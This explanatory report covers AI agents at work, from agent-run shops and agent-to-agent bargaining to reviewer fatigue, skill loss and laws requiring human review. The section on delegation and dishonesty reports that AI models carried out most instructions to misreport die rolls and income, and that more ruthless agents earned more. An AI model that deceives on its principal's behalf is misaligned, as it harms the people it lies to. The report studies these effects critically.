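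Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026), and the baristas put its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that by November the agent had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food because some had gone to waste in the summer. A barista said lunchtime customers found almost nothing to eat and left. This rests on one report, but it illustrates how workers can see why a business is losing customers while an agent controls the orders.

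### Agents bargaining with agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees in the San Francisco office volunteered to trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend and a week to advertise, haggle and agree deals on Slack. The agents made these deals without consulting the employees or getting their approval.

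The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told participants only afterwards which one was real. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table shows how having Opus instead of Haiku changed the results.

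| Measure | Effect of having the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Perceived fairness (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05, against 4.06 with Haiku |

These differences are substantial because the median item sold for $12. In the real market, the average person took part in about 5.4 deals, so at these rates a weaker agent would have cost them around $14. Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates could exaggerate the model's effect if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

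Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic cites another study in which people's instructions did affect the results. Participants in this experiment could choose their agent's tactics, but these seemed to matter less than the model, which Anthropic assigned.

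### A loss that nobody notices

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings, which were almost identical for both models, support this. But Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank these. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference. If 70% of people in this position truly preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample of 28 would fail to detect it about half the time.

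Participants could also compare what two agents had achieved with the same belongings, an advantage that ordinary users lack. Someone whose agent sells her bicycle for $38 would not normally learn that another agent could have got $65.

She would not have learned this from an approval button either. The button would have prevented the duplicate snowboard purchase, because the buyer knew he already owned one. But the bicycle's seller would only have been choosing between accepting $38 and keeping the bicycle. If she had expected about $30, she would reasonably have approved the sale, given what she knew, and the record would have shown a careful decision by a satisfied customer.

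The seller loses control as well as money. She could still change agents, reject the offer or sell the bicycle herself, but she has no reason to unless she suspects that the price is low. If her agent loses a few dollars on every deal, she may go on trusting it for years. Asking her whether anything went wrong would not reveal the loss, as with the failures that email users never notice.

People could already lose money this way by hiring a poor estate agent. But an owner who bargains for herself sees how quickly the buyer accepts, and can ask for more next time. If an AI agent bargains for her, she has to look for a comparison instead. A firm could give some of its orders to a second agent or a human buyer and compare the prices. Someone selling one bicycle can check what similar ones sell for, though that takes some of the time she meant to save by using an agent.

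The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered and traded with colleagues. They probably trusted Claude more than most people would. One told his agent that he didn't want colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Strangers might have complained more about prices, but their agents would probably also have faced tougher opponents. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers want the stronger one, but it assigned the models at random, which makes the difference in results fairly credible. The experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be in a commercial market.

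### Profiting from conduct nobody ordered

An agent can also get its user a better result by cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied whether delegation makes people more willing to profit from cheating. They used a standard test of honesty in which a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives one cent for each point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

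In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways. The researchers used these instructions to measure the honesty of those who delegated.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person, without a machine | 95% |
| The machine, with a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
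| The machine, trained on one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| The machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar rates among those who did.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral cost of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. To cheat with rules, a person has to write a rule like "when the die shows two, report six", which is plainly an order to lie. With the dial, she turns it towards profit and the machine increases profit by misreporting the rolls. She collects the same money without having to state the lie, so she can tell herself that she only asked for a good result.

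The dial itself could explain some of the drop, since only one end is for accuracy alone and a person might choose a middle setting without much thought. But the main findings held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The stakes were tiny, so the exact rates may not apply to a business deal.

Office workers usually instruct agents in words. When participants in a later experiment wrote their instructions, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But written instructions can also be vague. A purchasing clerk whose agent lies to win a discount might regret it, or she might have suspected it would happen and preferred not to ask. Her instruction to get the best price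 would look the same in both cases. An advertiser who sets only a target cost per sale can likewise benefit from misleading ads without asking for them.

A human assistant might refuse to lie. In the experiments, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models followed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar test about declaring income for tax. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so current agents may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating most, but this requires someone to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a rule against it.

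Requiring a person to approve each action could discourage dishonesty as well as catch errors. Someone who had seen the die show two would have to click "allow" on a report of six, so she could not claim ignorance of the false report. Köbis and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend avoiding designs that make it easy to plead ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction.

People can also get dishonest results without giving an agent any improper instruction, by choosing it on its record. In a supplementary study, participants who saw agents' past die-roll reports preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Petersson says more ruthless models made more money in Andon Labs' tests, according to etailment. A shop owner who picked the most profitable agent without asking why it earned more might therefore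 get a ruthless one.

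## Supervising agents all day: fatigue, workload and skill

When agents answer email, place orders and negotiate prices, the person who used to do this spends more of her day assigning tasks and checking results. Suppose a purchasing clerk has one agent answering suppliers, another comparing prices and a third updating stock records. One may finish in two minutes and another in twenty, and each time she has something to read. Most people would start another task while they waited. When an agent finishes, she has to remember what she asked it to do and why. Her old job had interruptions too, but she could usually finish with one supplier before opening the next message.

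### Eight months at a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, give the most detailed account of such a change in early findings published in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with 200 employees. According to El Observador's *Descubren un aumento “silencioso” de la carga laboral debido a la IA*, they observed work on site two days a week, followed the company's internal message channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

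People began doing work that others used to do. Product managers and designers wrote code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting what their colleagues had made with AI. Much of this happened in Slack threads or quick conversations at someone's desk, outside any formal review.

Employees also began working during breaks. They sent prompts over lunch or while a file loaded, and some sent a last one before leaving their desks so the AI could keep working while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, and some noticed only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

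They also kept more tasks going at once. Some ran several agents in parallel, or wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version. The article describes "a continual switching of attention" and frequent checking of AI outputs (quoted in FlowingData's *Less focused work with AI*, 2026). Simon Willison recognised this from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting (*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, 2026).

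Ye told Laura Counts, of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, that people spoke of momentum when describing individual moments of prompting, but said they felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye thinks a cycle can form in which people produce more, others come to expect it, and they then take on still more to meet that expectation. Nobody ordered the designers to write code, so at first they had more say over their work, but they have less once a manager counts on that code.

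The study is good evidence of how work can expand, but it can't show how common this is or how much of it AI caused. It covers one company, with no comparison group, in a year when the tools were new and exciting. A deadline or a hiring freeze could also have made people busier. The published findings also don't measure the value of the extra work, some of which may have been worth doing.

### What activity records add

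ActivTrak, the monitoring company whose March figures on email conflicted with the Copilot trial, published a second comparison in the autumn. It covered 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). The working day, from start to finish, averaged between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, averaged 37.8 minutes of uninterrupted work at a time, compared with 48.2 minutes for light users. Heavy users also switched applications 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 times for non-users.

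The difference in switching is small, at little more than one extra switch over a nine-hour day. The difference in hours is larger, but people who work long days have more time to reach 45 minutes of AI use, and people who work part-time or away from their computers are more likely to count as non-users. Tech Times UK acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish cause.

ActivTrak's earlier data also make it less likely that using AI adds much to working hours. In its March report, ActivTrak (2026) found that the share of employees using AI had risen by about 27 percentage points in two years, to 80%, while the average working day had shrunk by nine minutes. The smallest gap in the autumn figures was 50 minutes a day. If using AI caused a gap of that size, the 27-point rise should have lengthened the average day by about 14 minutes. Something else may have shortened the day at the same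 time, and the two reports cover different workers, but the simplest explanation for the gap is that busy people use more AI.

Workers with AI built into their main program switched applications 0.6 times an hour, while those who used it in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. Part of this gap must come from differences between their jobs. Infobae's *Los empleados que usan IA trabajan hasta 90 minutos más por día* (2026) notes that software engineers tend to have AI inside their programming tools, while operations managers coordinate teams across several platforms. Still, a clerk who must leave her mailbox to check on an agent will switch more often than one who can check on it there.

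### The survey on "AI brain fry"

In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies about AI and mental fatigue. Its article, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March, introduced the term "AI brain fry". The term means mental fatigue from excessive use of, interaction with or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*. Of the respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it at some point, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

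The rate was highest in marketing, at 26%, followed by human resources at 19%, while only about 9% of managers and leaders reported it (ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*). Marketing and recruitment are two of the fields where people now review a lot of AI output, so the pattern makes sense. But the survey is too small to measure single professions precisely. If 100 respondents worked in marketing, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

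BCG linked the mental strain called "brain fry" more to overseeing AI than to using it, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026). AllMind's *'AI brain fry' is real* summarizes the figures. Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Reported productivity rose among people using up to three AI tools and was lower among those using four or more. Among people with brain fry, 34% intended to quit their jobs, compared with 25% of the others. People with brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue, which matters for anyone whose job is to approve things.

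These are correlations between answers that people gave in the same survey. A worker with a demanding job may be more tired and also have more agents to watch, even if watching them doesn't tire her. The figures also don't show that anyone became slower after taking up a fourth tool. People with four tools may be those whose employers keep changing software. Another problem is that the definition already includes the cause, so anyone who answers yes accepts that AI produced the headache, rather than other work such as the month-end accounts. The word "ever" also puts a person who had one bad afternoon in the same group as someone who is exhausted every day.

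The survey also provides little evidence about how fatigue affects oversight. Workers with "brain fry" reported making more mistakes, but like the users who reported agents' failures, they could count only the ones they had noticed.

Consultants at BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI, wrote the study with researchers at the University of California, Riverside. BCG gains if managers believe they need help introducing AI well but would lose if they decided against AI altogether, so its interest doesn't clearly bias the results in one direction. The study's finding that people who oversee several agents are most at risk also fits what Ranganathan and Ye saw. Because the two studies used different methods, their agreement adds some support, though both rely heavily on workers' own explanations of why they felt tired.

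### When AI makes work lighter

Other evidence points the opposite way. Workers in the Copilot trial spent less time on email, including outside working hours. Because licences were allocated at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than either the field study or the survey. ActivTrak's March report also had positive findings that attracted less attention. The share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%, and the share it classed as overworked fell from 12% to 7%. AI users had 9% more days with healthy working patterns than non-users.

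ActivTrak's burnout figures call for about as much caution as its alarming ones. They are based on records of computer activity, which can show that someone stopped working late but not that she feels better. The reported fall in burnout also covers all employees, so it can't be attributed to AI.

What people do with the saved time may explain much of the disagreement. Copilot helped workers with email they already had to deal with, and the researchers detected no change in the number of tasks they did, according to Infobae. At the technology company, employees could use AI to start almost any task, and they used it that way. Both could happen to the same person. The clerk might finish her email an hour earlier and then spend that hour supervising a price comparison she would never have attempted by hand, which would leave her with less tedium but a fuller day.

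A drafted reply sits in the mailbox until the worker wants it, whereas an agent running in the background produces results at its own pace. BCG's distinction between using and overseeing AI suggests that this difference matters, but a survey can't settle whether it does. A better test would give similar teams the same agents, hold the workload constant for some and let it grow for the others.

Workers may also have little choice about how they use the time AI saves them. According to Infobae, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on Americans' time use from 2004 to 2023 linked greater exposure to AI with longer working hours and less leisure, especially where workers had little bargaining power. Nearly all of that period came before chatbots and agents, but the finding suggests caution about the Copilot result, because employers who see that email takes less time may eventually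 assign more work.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Even a rested reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognize a mistake. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire this knowledge when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

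Shen and Tamkin gave all the programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and told them to work as fast as they could. The programmers then took a quiz without AI. It tested the skills needed to review an agent's code (finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio) but not the ability to write code.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is still substantial. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred trials. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing to the assistant.

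Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. People in the AI group also used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
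| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The first and fourth groups both let the assistant write the code, but their scores were 47 points apart. Follow-up questions may not explain that gap, because the first group contained only two people and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked good questions may have been more able or more interested to begin with. The comparison between people with and without AI doesn't have this self-selection problem.

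The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, the participants had no need to know Trio afterwards, and being told to hurry may have led them to let the assistant do the work. It also measured how much people learned, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. However, the assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an old model, and Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with an agent that needs less from its user. Anthropic has no obvious interest in showing that AI hinders learning, which makes the result a little more credible.

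In one pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about a quarter did so despite more explicit warnings. Employers who ask staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known evidence on the loss of an existing skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection, a kind of AI, marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without this AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

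The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. That is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, they would have missed a growth in about six of every hundred patients.

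But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the two sets of patients may have differed. If doctors tended to switch the AI on for people they considered likely to have adenomas, the colonoscopies without AI would involve healthier patients, and the detection rate would fall even if every doctor looked as carefully as before. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for measured differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other changes over time.

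A larger Norwegian study did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced group was no better or worse after AI than before.

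This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a decline. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

The studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but it would be less reassuring for the clerk, who would have to catch her agent's mistakes while still relying on it every day.

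Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with computer-aided detection did better in their later independent colonoscopies, though they reviewed past records of only six doctors. Shen and Tamkin's programmers may have fared differently because their assistant could do the entire task, whereas the detection software points at something and the trainee still has to look at it and decide.

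### Email, campaigns and judgement

None of these studies tested people who answer suppliers' emails. The programming trial probably applies best to new employees. A new purchasing clerk who lets an agent write her first 500 replies may never learn which suppliers exaggerate their delivery problems, just as some of the programmers never learned how Trio worked. The trial applies much less to a clerk with ten years' experience. The colonoscopy studies involved experienced doctors, but finding a growth on a screen is a visual skill, and a laboratory can later confirm what the doctor removed. A clerk has no similar way to check whether her reply was too blunt.

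There is a little direct evidence on writing. Shen and Tamkin describe a short experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people used AI for tasks such as drafting a welcome email, a Facebook post and a performance review. AI improved the work, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that people did alone. This is a failure to learn from the AI, which is different from deskilling, the loss of skills people already had. Wiles and colleagues found much the same among consultants doing data science, who lost their added abilities when they no longer had the AI.

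Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. That could reflect lost ability, but it could equally mean that the task was easier, just as using a calculator presumably reduces mental work. To demonstrate deskilling in email, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided writing before and after months of using an agent, and compare them with colleagues who had none.

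Among studies of judgement, Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is the closest match to office work. Only the recruiters with the poorer algorithm improved with practice, which fits the idea that people learn by having to disagree with a machine or correct it.

It's harder to say what a marketer would lose. Few people can set bids better than software, so losing that skill to an agent may matter little. But planning a campaign involves knowing what customers will find insulting or dull, which people probably learn from campaigns that went badly. Even a marketer who plans everything herself gets unclear lessons, though, because sales depend on many things besides the campaign, whereas the programmers got an error message within seconds.

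### When attention and skill both fall

To catch an agent's mistake, a reviewer has to read the message properly and then recognise that something is wrong. Suppose a clerk properly reads 80% of her agent's replies and recognises 90% of the mistakes in those she reads, so she catches 72% of all mistakes (0.8 × 0.9). If a heavier workload cuts the share she reads properly to 60%, and lack of practice cuts the share she recognises to 70%, she catches only 42%. Neither share fell by more than a quarter, but she now misses 58% of mistakes, up from 28%.

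Fatigue and skill probably affect each other. An experienced clerk knows that errors tend to be in dates and quantities, so she can check a reply in a few seconds. A less skilled clerk has to either read everything with equal care, which is more tiring, or rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which even experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save effort, but they fail when the plan or the tests are wrong.

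Mitchell and colleagues claim that oversight degrades the overseer. The evidence for this is better on attention than on skill, since Anthropic's testers seemed to tire over a session of permission prompts. Evidence of skill loss is strong for beginners learning with a chatbot but mixed for experts. It also comes from different people doing different work from the testers, so it can't show whether attention and skill decline together in one person over a year of supervising agents.

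Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions to the models' output, so if a tired clerk approves an agent's mistake, the next version of the agent could be more likely to repeat it.

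## Laws that require a human decision

Several laws rely on a human reviewer to protect people from bad automated decisions, even though reviewers get tired and may lack the skill to spot a mistake. Some of these laws depend on whether the reviewer could have changed the result, while one requires the reviewer to find evidence that supports it.

Suppose a company's AI system scores 2,000 warehouse workers on speed and attendance, and proposes dismissing the 60 with the lowest scores. A manager who has the authority to refuse spends about a minute on each name and confirms them all. One man on the list was slow because his scanner kept failing, and one woman missed shifts because she was having cancer treatment. Laws differ on whether their dismissals count as the manager's decision or as automated ones.

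### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person "obtain human intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision.

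The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for a bank to get around the word "solely" by having an employee press the final button and saying that a person decided. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

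The court concluded that the score could itself be the decision, in these steps:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The word is therefore broad enough to cover a calculated score.
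3. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from personal data, so the score was based solely on automated processing.
4. Lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore had a significant effect on the applicant.
5. The score met all three conditions, even though the bank formally decided whether to lend.

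The court asked whether software alone had produced the score, not whether software alone had refused the loan. A bank employee therefore could not take the score outside Article 22 just by signing the refusal. Her actions mattered only as evidence of how much the bank relied on the score.

The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score only as preparation for the bank's decision. Applicants would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to explain the score's logic, and the bank generally would not know it. Workday similarly argues that its customers make the hiring decisions, although American law governs that case.

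The judgment doesn't specify how closely people must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on the German court's factual finding about refusals. If bank staff had approved a third of the applicants with low scores, the result might have been different. The case also involved two separate companies. An employer that runs its own software has the information that the bank lacked, so the argument about missing explanations is weaker for that employer, though the five steps could still apply.

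### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets oversight rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk and for the people who oversee them. These systems include those meant for hiring, promotion and dismissal. Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons".

The final Act is more detailed than the Commission's first proposal. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 14 now requires an overseer to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

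The Act describes automation bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It requires the maker to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to resist it. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were influenced by them. It is also hard to check whether an overseer is aware of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem to define clear standards for effective oversight and for recognising automation bias.

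Article 26 requires organisations, such as employers, that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. This does not replace any duty to inform or consult workers under other laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*.

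None of these oversight duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment and the other fields listed in the Act's Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the later dates to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakens a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

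Countries don't have to wait for these dates, because the AI Act lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

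The Act also changed when significant decisions of this kind are allowed. EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies, whereas UK law generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026).

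The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations that say which cases qualify. For now, the fullest explanation is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision before it affects the person. Every person's case should get this review, so spot checks don't count. Helping to design the system doesn't count either.

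The guidance gives the example of an employee who gets a warning for lateness. A clocking-in system flags the late arrivals, but an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue the warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but doesn't say how long the review took. Checking a few arrival times might take very little time.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence suggesting that employers' automated recruitment tools did more than support decisions. Most employers thought support was all the tools provided, because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In one case study, the software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager can read all their answers, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked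 the button. The same recruitment round can therefore include both human and automated decisions.

The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process could pass even if the reviewer read nothing, as long as she had the chance to object.

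The ICO could still change its interpretation. Its consultation closed in May, and Mondaq reported that final guidance would follow in the summer. In November, however, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### California's rules

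California has two sets of rules that could apply to the manager. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's consumer privacy law calls for regulations on "access and opt-out rights" for automated decision technology. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised these regulations in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including dismissals, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

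Under the regulations, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must notify workers before using the technology and let them either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.

The other law, SB 947, deals mainly with dismissal and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In the text given by GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system when deciding to fire someone, but may rely on one "primarily" if the employer directs a person to "corroborate the decision". This is narrower than the ban described in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, which reported that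 employers may not rely on AI to decide to fire someone.

The reviewer can corroborate the AI's output in a dismissal case with the data behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This requires more of her than a right to object does, but she also starts by looking for reasons to agree with the output. Endsley's account of anchoring suggests this is a poor way to find mistakes.

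The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. It must also name a contact for more information and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts may have to decide what it means.

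Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and work assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Legislators narrowed the new bill further by removing a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves, according to the summaries of its successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law.

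### Sixty dismissals in an hour

The table applies each test to the warehouse manager, assuming that all the rules were in force and that each covered her employer.

| Test | Would her review satisfy it? | Consequence if not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | The dismissals are prohibited unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Possibly | The maker or the employer has broken the Act |
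| UK, meaningful involvement | Almost certainly not | The employer must provide safeguards, including human review on request |
| UK, intelligence services' test | Yes | – |
| California privacy regulations | Probably not | The employer must give notice and offer an opt-out or an appeal |
| California, SB 947 | Only if she corroborated each dismissal | The employer faces a penalty of $500 per violation |

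The outcome under the GDPR depends partly on whether the SCHUFA reasoning applies within one company. If it does, the AI's proposal probably counts as the decision, because the manager followed it every time. If it doesn't, a court would have to decide whether her review was more than a formality. The employer could try to use the contract exception, but it would struggle to show that it needed software to dismiss people, since managers have always done so without it.

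The company might comply with the AI Act even if the manager read almost nothing. The Act requires that the system allow effective oversight and that the overseer have the right training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case and no standard for how many errors she must catch. The workers' lawyers could argue that 60 cases an hour left her without the "necessary support", but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

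Under UK law, the manager's role seems much like that of the one who glanced at the candidates marked red. Data protection law would not automatically make the dismissals unlawful, but the workers could demand a human review. The woman with cancer might have a stronger claim because, if the system used data about her illness, the company would need her explicit consent or another narrow legal ground for a solely automated decision. Employment law might also protect both workers.

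SB 947 could prevent one of the two mistakes but not the other. If the manager opened the woman's personnel file, she might see the medical leave and refuse to confirm the dismissal. But if she checked the man's score against his recorded speeds, the figures would match, because the faulty scanner had affected both. She could corroborate his dismissal in good faith, and the law lets her use the same data as the system.

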